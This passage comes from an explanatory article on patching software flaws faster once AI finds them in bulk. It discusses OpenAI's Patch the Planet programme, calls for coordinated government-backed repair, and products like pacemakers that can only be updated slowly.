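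Faster fixing may also reduce the short seller's profit, because a company that can promise a fix this week gives investors less reason to sell. No study has tested this. Faster fixing also protects customers against spies and ransomware groups, and it places no burden on honest researchers or honest short sellers.

OpenAI agrees that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to dealing with them. Its Patch the Planet programme pays engineers to check findings and help maintainers with repairs. In the first week, the engineers found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects and proposed 64 code changes, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). That is promising, but a proposed change protects nobody until maintainers accept it and users install it. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* summarises an article by Melissa Hathaway, who wants governments to help coordinate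 large-scale patching and invest steadily in automated repair.

Attackers can now study a patch as soon as it appears, so writing fixes faster is not enough. Silvanovich urges software makers to speed up installation or protect users in other ways, such as temporarily switching off the flawed part of a program. People who depend on that part will lose a feature, and a rushed update can break a working system.

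Some products will stay slow to repair no matter how quickly AI writes the fix. St. Jude's pacemakers, for example, could be updated only at a clinic. For products like these, advance warning to the maker matters most.
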